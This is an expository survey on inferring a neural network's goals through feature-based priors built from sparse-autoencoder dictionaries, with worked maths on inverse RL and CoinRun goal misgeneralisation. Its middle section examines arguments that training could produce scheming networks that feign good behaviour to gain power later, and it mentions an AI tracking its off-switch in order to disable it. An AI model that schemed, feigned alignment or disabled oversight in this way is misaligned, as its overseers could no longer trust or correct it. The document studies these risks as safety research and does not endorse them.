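# Building priors over a network's goals from its own learned features

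## Why inferring a network's goals needs a prior, and how features can supply one

A neural network that plays a game or answers questions well often acts as though it were trying to bring something about. AI safety researchers want to know what that is, because it affects how the network will act in situations its training didn't include. Watching the network seldom settles the question, since several different goals usually lead to the same actions. A candidate statement of what the network is trying to bring about is called a *goal hypothesis*. Anyone who picks one is relying, explicitly or implicitly, on a *prior*, the probability they gave each hypothesis before considering the network's behaviour.

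Stating hypotheses about a network's goals and comparing their simplicity requires a vocabulary. Researchers have mostly used their own words and variables. A less explored option is to use the properties the network has learned to distinguish, and to count a goal as simple if it takes few of those properties to state. Interpretability methods can partly recover these properties from the network's activations.

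### Many rewards, one behaviour

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives an example from the platform game CoinRun, where an agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, which usually sat at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. Throughout training, "collect the coin" and "go to the end of the level" had matched the agent's actions equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, and argues that training in an ambiguous environment may result in *goal misgeneralisation*, where the agent keeps its skills in new situations but applies them to the wrong goal.

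The ambiguity is far wider in the mathematics of reinforcement learning than the two options in CoinRun suggest. A goal is represented as a reward function f(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and behaviour as a policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring the reward from the policy. Some ambiguity is unavoidable because a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal.

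Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains for one convenient class of agents, those that maximise future reward plus a bonus, of size λ, for keeping their choices random (the "maximum-entropy" setting). Write v(s) for the total that such an agent can expect from state s onwards, γ for the discount factor that shrinks the contribution of later steps, and T(s′|s, a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The optimal policy is then

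π(a|s) = exp{ [ f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) − v(s) ] / λ },

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

An observer who knows the policy knows only the first term on the right. Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function, and that each choice of v yields exactly one reward with π as its optimal policy and v as its value function. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy places n(k − 1) independent constraints on them, which leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

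A made-up world with two places, A and B, and two buttons illustrates this freedom. The left button always leads to A and the right button always leads to B. An agent with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5 presses the right button 90% of the time. A reward of 4.4 for being in B, with nothing for A, produces this policy. So does a penalty of 4.4 for being in A, with nothing for B. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) introduces the subject with this ambiguity: an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. A reward of 2.2 for each press of the right button, regardless of place, also produces the same policy. If the buttons' destinations are swapped, so that the right button leads to A, an agent that likes B switches to the left button, while an agent that likes pressing the right button keeps doing so and spends most of its time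 in A.

Cao and colleagues' solution is also, in effect, rewiring. They show that an observer who sees the optimal policy for one reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally, apart from the randomness that the λ term rewards, which can't be assumed of a trained network.

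Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions. Every policy then has absurd explanations. One is a planner that ignores its reward, together with a reward of zero. Another is a planner that always takes the best immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else. A third is a planner that always takes the worst immediate reward, together with the negative of that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule these out, because in any reasonable computer language the absurd pairs are among the shortest to write, and flipping the sign of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length.

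Their argument concerns human preferences, and their observer sees only the policy. Someone who studies a trained network can also look inside it, so the result leaves more room for inference about networks than the paper's title suggests. It still gives reason for caution about simplicity, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Switching between any two languages changes the lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. A simplicity prior over goals therefore amounts to a choice of language that has to be justified.

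### Bayes' rule for goals

Bayes' rule gives the prior its place in the inference. For a goal hypothesis G and observed behaviour B,

P(G|B) = P(B|G) P(G) / Σ P(B|G′) P(G′),

with the sum running over all the rival hypotheses G′. For two rivals it takes a simpler form: the odds after the observation equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the rivals gave to the behaviour.

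Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 4 to 1 for "collect the coin" against "go to the end of the level". With the coin in its usual place, a successful run has the same probability under each goal, say 0.9. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and even a million such runs leave the odds at 4 to 1. Then someone moves the coin, and the agent runs past it. If that had a probability of 0.05 under "collect the coin" and 0.9 under "go to the end of the level", the odds fall to 4 × 0.05 / 0.9, or 2 to 9. But a researcher can only run such a test for rival goals they have thought of, in situations they can stage. Until they run one, the odds between the rival goals depend entirely on the prior.

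Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied Bayes' rule to reward functions. They assume that an agent with reward R takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(α Q(s, a, R)), where Q is the total reward if the agent takes a and then acts optimally, and α is the observer's confidence in the agent's skill. Multiplying these probabilities over the observed steps gives P(B|G), which Bayes' rule combines with the prior. In their opening example, three different rewards explain one policy in a world of four states. They also show that an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell implicitly uses a prior, though its description mentions none. When the agent's policy is optimal and fully known, the algorithm returns the same answer as Bayes' rule with a prior under which most rewards are likely to be close to zero.

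### Human concepts as the vocabulary

A *human-concept prior* expresses goal hypotheses, and measures their simplicity, in words or variables that people chose. Ramachandran and Amir built one for adventure games. They described each state of the game by variables such as hasKey and doorLocked, and expected states that differ in a single variable to have related rewards. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) similarly recommends that, when learning from human demonstrations, reward functions be written as compositions of abstract states and their relations, because human goals are built that way. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) measures simplicity by sparsity. It draws random rewards for only a few of the possible state-action transitions, so a goal is simple if few transitions carry any reward. This method needs no English nouns, but the researcher still defines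 the states.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) offers a general way to describe such choices. It treats a goal as an expression in a goal language and compares several of these languages, including ordinary reward functions, temporal logic and programs that produce rewards. Different expressions can stand for nearly the same goal, as "eat out less" and "cook at home more" do. The second makes planning easier, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Expressions of the same goal can also differ in length, and a simplicity prior will then give them different probabilities.

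A *feature-based prior* uses a goal language whose basic terms come from the network's learned features. Both the goal hypotheses and the measure of simplicity refer to those features.

### Features, directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of d numbers, called activations, which we can treat as a vector x. A *feature* is a property of the input or situation that the network encodes in these activations. The usual hypothesis is that the network encodes a feature along a *direction*, which is a vector in the same space, and that the feature is more strongly present the further x extends in that direction.

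One way to find a direction is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. To look for coins, a researcher collects activations from screens with and without a coin, then fits a vector w and a number c so that σ(w·x + c) gives the probability of a coin for activations x, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The vector w is a candidate direction for "coin". Researchers can only train probes for properties they have already thought of.

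A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) works without names. It has to deal with *superposition*: a network can hold more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, and this is practical as long as few of the features occur at once. An SAE tries to undo the packing by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the form that Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, write out, with the symbols slightly changed, it consists of an encoder

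h = ReLU(E x + b)

and a decoder

x̂ = D h,

which training adjusts together so as to minimise the average over many activation vectors of

‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖h‖₁.

The matrix E and the vector b turn the d activations into K new numbers, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Each of the K columns of D is a direction, and together they form the *dictionary*. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the entries of h, which drives most of them to exactly zero. The coefficient α, which is unrelated to the α in the Bayesian model, balances the two terms. After training, each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few columns. People or other language models then label the columns by looking at the inputs that activate them.

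Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that the method assumes networks encode features linearly, whereas some research suggests that networks also have features that no single direction captures, which a dictionary can miss. The dictionary also depends partly on chance. In the largest model they tested, two SAEs that differed only in their random starting point shared 30% of their features.

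### A prior measured in bits

The simplest feature-based prior treats a goal as a weighted sum of n features from a dictionary of K. Picking one entry out of K takes log₂ K bits, so the *description length* of the goal, the number of bits needed to state it, is

cost(G) = n log₂ K + bits for the n weights,

and the prior is

P(G) ∝ 2^(−cost(G)).

Every extra bit halves the probability, so the 4 to 1 odds in the coin example correspond to a difference of two bits. The formula assigns few bits to goals that refer to complicated concepts, because it counts only the bits needed for a *pointer*, a reference to something the network already represents, and not the bits needed to build the concept.

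Such a prior gives much more probability to goals with fewer features. The largest dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained have about 131,000 entries, or 2¹⁷, so naming a feature takes 17 bits. If each weight takes another 4 bits, a goal with one feature takes 21 bits and a goal with three takes 63. The prior then makes the shorter goal 2⁴² times as probable as the longer one, a factor of more than four trillion. To bring the odds back to even, a researcher would need 42 independent observations, each twice as probable under the longer goal as under the shorter one.

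With a prior that steep, small details of the dictionary matter a great deal. A CoinRun agent's dictionary might have 1,024 entries, so that naming one takes 10 bits, with another 3 bits for its weight. If the dictionary has an entry for the end of the level but none for coins, a researcher has to describe a coin with two entries, such as "round" and "yellow". "Go to the end of the level" then takes 13 bits and "collect the coin" takes 26, which makes the odds 8,192 to 1 against the coin. In plain English, each goal is a short phrase about one familiar thing, and someone who knows what the game is about might well favour the coin, so the two observers could draw opposite conclusions from the same behaviour. If another dictionary for the same agent had a coin entry, both goals would take 13 bits and the odds would be even.

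The formula has gaps that a working version would have to fill. It includes no bits for stating n. If features can repeat and their order counts, the goals of each length receive the same total weight, so the probabilities have a finite sum only if one caps n or adds bits to encode it. The formula also does not help with the sign problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. "Seek coins" and "avoid coins" name the same feature and take the same number of bits, and only behaviour, combined with some assumption about the agent's competence, can distinguish them.

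### Other ways to set the weight

Description length treats every entry in the dictionary alike. A cruder rule is based only on whether the network represents the features a goal needs, and gives the goal little or no probability if one is missing. A low probability is safer than zero, because the dictionary may lack a feature that the network has, and no amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero.

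A finer rule accounts for how *salient* the feature is, meaning how prominent it is for the network. Instead of assigning every feature the same log₂ K bits, one can assign each feature −log₂ q bits, where q is its share of all feature activations. A feature with a share of one in sixteen then gets 4 bits, and one with a share of one in a million gets about 20.

The closest thing to a tested salience prior is in Brown and Young (2026), *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. The agents tended to follow shape more than colour. To predict such preferences from training alone, Brown and Young give an object with features φ the value φ·Sw. Training changes w, while the "saliency matrix" S stays fixed.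 If w starts at 0, training on a goal object with features φ gives an object with features φ′ a value proportional to φ′·SSᵀφ, so the diagonal entries of SSᵀ act as learning rates for the individual features. The model uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, and a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two.

That is good evidence that salience helps predict which goal an agent will acquire, at least in mazes and for one type of network. It falls short of a feature-based prior because the experimenters built the features, colours and shapes, into the objects, and because S comes from the preferences of many agents, not from any one agent's activations.

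A prior can also favour features that would drive behaviour after only a small change to the network's weights. Training moves the weights in small steps, so it is more likely to reach a goal close to the current network. If Δ is the smallest change that would make a feature drive behaviour, the prior can be proportional to exp(−‖Δ‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how far training is likely to move the weights. This prior can rank features differently from one based on salience, since a network may represent the colour of the sky very clearly and still need large weight changes before the sky affects what it does.

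### Why use the network's features at all

The main reason to build a prior from a network's own features is that a network cannot pursue what it does not represent. If the parts of a CoinRun agent that select its actions do not distinguish coins from anything else, the agent may collect coins without having them as its goal. A prior built from human concepts can still assign most of its probability to coins being the goal. Coin pixels reach the first layer of any agent that sees the screen, so the test for representation should be whether information about coins reaches the layers that choose actions in a form they can use.

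The opposite worry is that a network may represent and pursue something for which people have no word. A prior over a list of goals written in English would give it no probability. The evidence that dictionaries contain features of this kind is indirect. Paulo and Belrose generated automated explanations for every feature in two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries and tested how well each explanation distinguished text that activates the feature from text that does not. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored below 0.62. A low score could mean that the feature is a concept without a name, but it could equally mean that the explanation is clumsy or that the feature is an accident of training the SAE. The last possibility has some support, because features that turned up in fewer of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs tended to score lower.

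No published work appears to combine all the steps. Ramachandran and Amir provide the Bayesian method, but with variables that people named. Shehab and colleagues prefer rewards that a small number of features can express, but they fit those features to behaviour and never look at activations. Marks and colleagues trained probes on SAE outputs to estimate what feedback a language model had absorbed, but did not weigh rival goals against each other. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extracts an agent's map of its surroundings and its plans from its activations, to judge its actions against its beliefs as well as the facts. There is little theoretical work either, and Abel and Ho remark that questions of description length have been "somewhat absent thus far" from accounts of preferences. The missing experiment would take a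 trained agent's feature dictionary, write rival goals in it, measure each goal's description length in bits, and then check which goal the agent pursues in situations where those goals call for different actions. It would also have to ensure that the prior does not count the same evidence twice, since the training that shaped the agent's behaviour also shaped its features.

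## The proposal that a goal is a pointer into the network's world model

The idea that a goal needs only a pointer comes from a debate about whether training could produce AI systems that deceive the people who train them. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) considered a network that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later. During training, such a network would act exactly like one with the intended goal, so Hubinger asked which of the two training is more likely to find. This is a question about priors.

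### A network in three parts

Hubinger pictures a trained network as a *world model*, which represents how its environment is and behaves, an optimisation procedure, which looks for actions that achieve something, and an objective, which specifies what to achieve. He doubts that real networks divide so neatly, but the picture makes their complexity easy to add up:

C(network) = C(world model) + C(optimisation procedure) + C(objective),

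where C is the number of bits it takes to write a part down. Any network that does well at a varied and difficult task needs much the same knowledge and much the same ability to plan. In a comparison of two such networks those terms cancel, and only the objectives can make one network simpler than the other.

The objective could be a full description of what the trainers want, which takes many bits if that is complicated. It could also be a pointer, such as "do whatever these people want", with the world model filling in the details. Or it could be something unrelated and long-term, such as collecting gold coins for ever. The network would then behave well in training because that helps it collect coins later. Hubinger concludes that the unrelated objective is the simplest if the training task is complicated enough, because "gold coins" takes the same number of bits whatever the task. The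 one disadvantage he counts is that the network is slower, because it has to work out its good behaviour from its real objective every time it acts.

Elsewhere in the talk he describes how training could build a pointer. Early on, a CoinRun agent might steer its actions with a crude coin detector that makes mistakes. Its world model improves at the same time, because knowledge of the environment is useful for almost everything the agent does. At some point the world model represents coins better than the detector does. *Gradient descent*, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to improve its performance, can then improve performance by connecting the agent's choice of actions to the world model's representation of coins. As this connection strengthens, the detector loses its influence.

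A pointer can take few bits and still pick out the wrong thing. Hubinger compares a network with such a pointer to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but may be the person who hatched the egg. The network could point to whatever one person says, or to a number stored in a computer, and either would match the trainers' wishes most of the time. He expects the simplest pointers to refer to "things that are directly in the model's ontology", meaning things the network already represents, and a feature-based prior makes this expectation measurable.

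The proposal assumes that the network has a world model. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise across goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. It also shows that this model must become more accurate as the agent's performance improves or its goals become more complex. The proof extracts the model from the agent's policy, so it shows that the agent has this knowledge, but not that the network stores it as separate concepts that another part of the network could refer to.

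### Which kind of simplicity

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) contains the most detailed examination of Hubinger's argument. He uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later. In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of the report also published separately, he distinguishes several things people mean when they call a network's goal simple.

Hubinger mostly uses "simplicity" to mean what Carlsmith calls *re-writing simplicity*, which is the length of the program you get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a programming language such as Python. That length depends on the language. Carlsmith prefers *parameter simplicity*, the number of the network's parameters, or weights, that the algorithm takes up. It is hard to measure exactly, but it requires no outside language, and parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

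He also warns against a "trivial" sense of simplicity, in which a simple hypothesis is just a probable one. If any of a thousand townspeople could be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" has a higher prior than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only because more people fit the first description. Occam's razor is the substantive claim that hypotheses which are simpler by some independent measure are also more probable. A simplicity prior over goals needs such a measure and a reason to think that training favours goals that score well on it.

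Carlsmith is most convinced by the argument that networks favour simple algorithms because using fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other uses, which should improve performance. He is less sure about the common argument that networks favour simple functions because patterns in the real world tend to be simple. That might explain why a network draws a straight line through points that lie in a row, but it gives much less reason to expect simple goals, because there is usually no true goal in the world that a simple guess would be more likely to match.

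### What the concept costs, and what the pointer costs

Carlsmith first estimates how much a network could save by leaving a complicated concept such as honesty out of its goal. Suppose a language model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each concept takes at most

0.01 × 10¹² / 10⁴ = 10⁶

parameters. A goal that took a single parameter would save 999,999 of them, about a millionth of the network. Strictly speaking, the division gives an average, so honesty itself could take more. On the other hand, concepts can share parameters, and then adding one more may cost much less than the average.

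Even this small saving is mostly unavailable, because a deceptive network also needs the concept of honesty. It has to know what its trainers want in order to act as if it wanted the same. Carlsmith, following a later paper by Hubinger and colleagues, therefore replaces the complexity of the goal with its complexity given the world model W:

C(G | W) = the bits needed to specify the goal G for a network that already has W.

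His example compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi is probably the harder concept to learn. But once a network has learned both, it is unclear why pursuing wabi-sabi should take more parameters than pursuing pleasure. Either objective can be "go for that", where "that" refers to a concept the network already has.

The harder concept would be a more complex goal only if it were also harder to point to. Carlsmith imagines a database that lists the network's concepts from simplest to most complex. Pleasure, which takes 23 parameters to represent, might be entry 15, and wabi-sabi, which takes 10,000, might be entry 125,355. In binary, 15 has 4 digits and 125,355 has 17, so the pointer to wabi-sabi is 13 bits longer. He offers this only as a toy example, since nobody has shown that networks store concepts this way, or that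 the concepts easiest to represent are also the easiest to connect to behaviour.

His second estimate limits the difference in length between pointers without assuming any particular order. Suppose the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts, a generous assumption since that is over a thousand for every parameter in a trillion-parameter network. Each concept can have its own string of 50 binary digits, so an efficient scheme needs no more than 50 bits per concept on average. If the intended goal has a pointer of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, then the simplest rival can save at most 50 parameters, or one part in twenty billion of the network. But a goal that refers to an obscure concept could need more than 50 bits, because with every 50-digit string in use, a scheme can shorten some pointers only by lengthening others.

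### When small costs matter

Fifty parameters out of a trillion sounds negligible. Under the prior based on description length, though, a difference of 50 bits makes one goal 2⁵⁰ times as probable as another, a factor of about a thousand trillion. Whether pointer costs matter therefore depends on how strongly training penalises each bit. One way to write this is

P(G) ∝ 2^(−β c(G)),

where c(G) is the length of the pointer in bits and β is the strength of the penalty. The description-length prior has β = 1. That would be appropriate if training resembled a random draw of programs, in which every bit has to come out right by chance. If training favours short pointers only because they free parameters for other uses, β should be close to zero, since a few spare parameters in a trillion hardly improve performance.

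In Carlsmith's toy database, the 13-bit difference makes pleasure 8,192 times as probable a goal as wabi-sabi if β = 1, but only about 1.09 times as probable if β = 0.01. The pointer argument does not specify the value of β.

If β is small, or if all pointers have about the same length, the simplicity prior is nearly flat over the concepts a network represents. It still favours goals that refer to one concept over goals that combine several, and goals the network can point to over goals it would have to build. But it becomes sensitive to the number of concepts of each kind. If a CoinRun agent had one concept for coins and forty for different things found near the end of the level, a flat prior would give the forty together odds of 40 to 1 over the coin concept.

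### Hydrogen and gold coins

If β is large, the prior makes predictions that are hard to believe. Carlsmith's version of the simplicity argument for scheming relies only on the length of the pointer. In his imaginary database, the intended goal might be entry 12,634 and reward might be entry 35,364, which take 14 and 16 bits to specify. A scheming network performs well whatever its long-term goal is, so training can select a goal from the first hundred entries, which take 7 bits or fewer.

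On this argument, a network's goal need not have anything to do with its training. If "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal for a network with a detailed world model, strong selection for simplicity would produce a network with that goal, even if it had been trained entirely on collecting gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path by which training changes a network. A network that pursues coins early in training seems more likely to end up with a goal about gold things in general than one about hydrogen. Human goals are also related to survival and reproduction in ways we can understand, which would be surprising if evolution had simply selected the goals that were easiest to encode.

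One reply is that concepts that matter during training become easier to pursue. "Threat" seems like a simpler concept to people than "hydrogen", presumably because threats mattered more to our ancestors. Similarly, a CoinRun agent might have a short pointer to coins and a long one to hydrogen. Brown and Young's maze experiments loosely fit this, since their agents' preferences depended on both what training had rewarded and how salient each feature was. But as Carlsmith points out, the intended goal and the reward are also highly relevant in training, so they should become easier to pursue too. The reply therefore gives a reason to think a goal about hydrogen is less likely, but no reason to think scheming is more likely.

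A flat prior also has the hydrogen problem, because it gives hydrogen the same weight as coins. An agent that openly looked for hydrogen would soon perform badly and reveal its goal, but one that collected coins now so that it could pursue hydrogen later would match all the training data. To make coins more probable than hydrogen in that case, a prior has to account for salience or the path that training took.

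### Disputes over counting goals

A flat prior weights any group of goals by how many goals it contains, and this kind of reasoning has critics. According to the *counting argument* for scheming, training will probably find a schemer, because many long-term goals would lead a network to scheme and only a few goals would make it perform well without scheming. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 raised to the power 99,999,008 different functions give the right answers on the training set. The network learned to add even though almost all of these functions fail on the remaining problems.

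Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. If the only options are "it happens" and "it doesn't happen", every event gets a probability of one half. They also doubt that simplicity can replace counting. An efficient code gives likely things short descriptions, so calling a goal simple because its description is short may just restate that it is likely.

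This is a serious problem for a prior over learned concepts. A flat prior needs a list of concepts, and a researcher who divides "coin" into "coin on the ground" and "coin in the air" doubles the prior probability of "coin" relative to every other concept without learning anything about the agent. Unequal pointer lengths don't solve this unless they come from an independent fact about the network, such as the number of weights training would have to change.

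In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Carlsmith defends a weaker use of counting. If Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and a single Indian one, it is reasonable to guess that he went to a Chinese one. That guess remains reasonable after we learn that Bob once played golf despite the city's thousand cinemas. On this view, the fact that networks generalise does little to discredit counting when we know nothing else. Carlsmith agrees that direct evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh any count, just as learning that Bob loves Mexican food would change our guess about the restaurant. In *Scheming AIs* he adds that if Bob might prefer a whole cuisine, it makes sense to spread some of the probability evenly over cuisines before dividing it among restaurants. A prior over goals could treat families of related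 concepts the same way, so that splitting one concept would not change its family's weight, although a researcher would still have to choose the families.

Hubinger's reply, also in the comments, uses bits instead of a count of goals. Suppose the simplest intended objective takes *a* bits to specify. A long-term objective needs *l* bits to make it long-term and *b* more to specify what it is about, so its total length, *l* + *b*, may be greater than *a*. But if any choice of the last *b* bits would lead to scheming, a random string of bits produces some scheming objective with probability 2^(−*l*) and the intended one with probability 2^(−*a*). With *a* = 20, *l* = 10 and *b* = 15, the intended objective is 32 times as probable as any particular long-term objective, but long-term objectives as a group are 1,024 times as probable as the intended one.

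The arithmetic is correct, and it also applies to feature-based priors, where the most probable single goal can belong to an improbable group. Its relevance to real networks is less clear. One of the essay's authors replies that there is no reason to expect reasoning about random programs to carry over to neural networks. Hubinger accepts that applying such theory to real training is "quite fraught", but thinks informal reasoning is worse.

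### Whether networks have a place for a pointer

The proposal also requires the network to store the pointer somewhere. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce a separate "goal slot" whose contents could change while the rest of the network stayed the same. Such a slot would be inefficient, because the network would have to keep knowledge and skills irrelevant to its current goal in case another goal needed them. They argue that training usually gets better results from a network that specialises in its task, and that what we call its goal may just be a summary of many learned habits.

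Even an explicitly stored objective may predict little about a system's behaviour. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system that generates N plans for an operation, has a classifier estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. The choice depends on which plans the generator tends to produce as well as on the objective. If N is very large, the system may pick a plan that exploits a flaw in the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating theatre and never performing surgery. P(B|G) therefore depends on the whole system, and a prior over the contents of the slot is only part of the Bayesian calculation. Carlsmith replies that explicitly represented goals do explain a lot of human behaviour. His example is that people buy flights to New York because they want to be there and can see how the flight will get them there.

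Some experimental evidence now supports a movable goal representation, although only for short-term goals. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 64-layer language model lists of two to four coding tasks, such as checking whether a list contains palindromes. They looked for a representation of the next task in the outputs of the model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. They copied head outputs from a run in one programming language into a run in another, and selected a small set of 122 heads that made the model start the first run's task in the second run's language. Across 253 task lists, copying these heads' outputs from Python into C++ made the model carry out the original task, at least in part, in up to 96% of cases. When the researchers copied the same outputs into a separate run that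 asked what operation was under way, the model gave a matching description over 90% of the time, three tokens (short pieces of text) before the code for the task began. A second language model judged these matches and accepted partial ones.

This is close to what the pointer picture requires. A compact signal specifies what to do, and the rest of the network works out how to do it in the language at hand. But Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model gets this signal by repeatedly re-reading the instructions in the prompt and comparing them with the code written so far, rather than from a permanent slot. They could redirect the model in the middle of a task by changing what the heads read. When they cut the 122 heads off from the text, the model could still do most of the tasks, and its performance fell sharply only when they cut off 250. If training had put a goal into the weights,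 the model would have no instructions to re-read, so these results show that networks can use something like a pointer, but not that they store their long-term goals as one.

### Searching for objectives

If some goals are pointers, a researcher might read them off directly, without much need for a prior. *Objective detection* aims to do this. It defines an objective as the criterion by which a network selects actions that lead to a particular outcome. The criterion must include information about the outcome, since otherwise the network couldn't use it to distinguish useful actions from useless ones. In a changing environment, some of that information must also be current. For example, an AI system trying to disable its off-switch would need to track where the switch is and who is guarding it. A researcher can therefore look for variables that carry information about possible targets and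 influence the choice of action.

These conditions narrow the search, but many variables other than the goal also meet them. A maze agent has to track the walls and its own position whatever it is looking for, and an agent that avoids an object has to track it as carefully as one that seeks it. If the target never moves, as with the top-right corner of the maze, there may be no changing variable to find. For now, the method is better suited to listing candidate goals than to identifying the actual one, and researchers would still have to weigh the candidates using a prior and further experiments.

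The form of the representation can also make a goal hard to find. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that a language model moving through a grid encoded a rough map with the approximate location of its goal. The encoding was non-linear, so a dictionary of directions could miss it. When the model reasoned before acting, its activations also shifted from information about the map towards information about the next move, so the results of a search for the goal could depend on when the activations were recorded.

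In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a problem that would remain even with perfect measurements. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese it can eat now, or to stop being hungry. In general, if propositions p₁ to pₙ describe a goal, adding one more gives a slightly different goal that may be very hard to distinguish from the original. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. That seems too strong for some of their own examples, since a researcher could swap the piece of cheese for another and see whether the mouse still runs towards it. A description-length prior could also separate such goals, but it favours the goal without the extra proposition only if the network has no single concept that already includes that proposition. If the mouse's brain had a single concept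 for "cheese I can eat now" and no separate concept of cheese, the more specific goal would have the shorter pointer.

The pointer argument depends on the world model already being divided into concepts, each with its own address. But one can divide a world model into parts in many ways without changing any of its predictions. The length of a goal's description then depends on the division, as it did on the choice of dictionary for the CoinRun agent. One way to choose between divisions is to prefer parts that survive further learning. For example, an agent that finds out what coins are made of should still have its concept of a coin. This favours parts that many different models of the same environment would share. But the parts that matter for a network's goals are the ones it uses to select its actions, and these may be different.

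## What maze and platform-game agents represent, and what they go on to pursue

Small agents that play simple video games are useful for checking how a network's features relate to its goal, because researchers can retrain them hundreds of times, inspect their internals, and move or recolour the objects they might be pursuing. The CoinRun evidence is about whether an agent represents the coin at all. In mazes with coloured shapes, agents respond to several features of the goal object, and the evidence is about which features influence them most.

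### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first showed that CoinRun agents run past a moved coin while still avoiding obstacles and enemies. The failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level.

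These agents have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and is used in training to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the right-hand end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor seems to have learned "move right" and the critic "reach the wall", two different goals that had both looked like "go to the end of the level".

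"Move right" is an awkward goal for a feature-based prior because it refers to an action, which the network may not encode as a property of anything on the screen. A dictionary built from the image-processing layers could have entries for walls and coins but none for moving right. The prior would then favour "reach the wall" over the goal the agent actually pursues. So the list of goal hypotheses has to include habits of action as well as objects.

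The coin may still have some effect on the agent. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and their agents missed the visible coin less often. In a similar comparison in *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about fixing the problem, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, so the standard agent probably hit most of its coins in passing. If the small difference is real, the coin's pixels affect what the agent does. This wouldn't show that the agent recognises coins, since it might mistake a coin for a platform or an enemy and jump at a different moment.

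### A helper that could see only the agent's activations

The strongest claim that these agents do not represent the coin comes from *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). In its experiment, a CoinRun agent that had trained with the coin at the end of every level could ask for help. Whenever it asked, an expert agent trained with randomly placed coins chose the next action. Ideally, the agent would ask for help as soon as it met a coin in an unfamiliar place.

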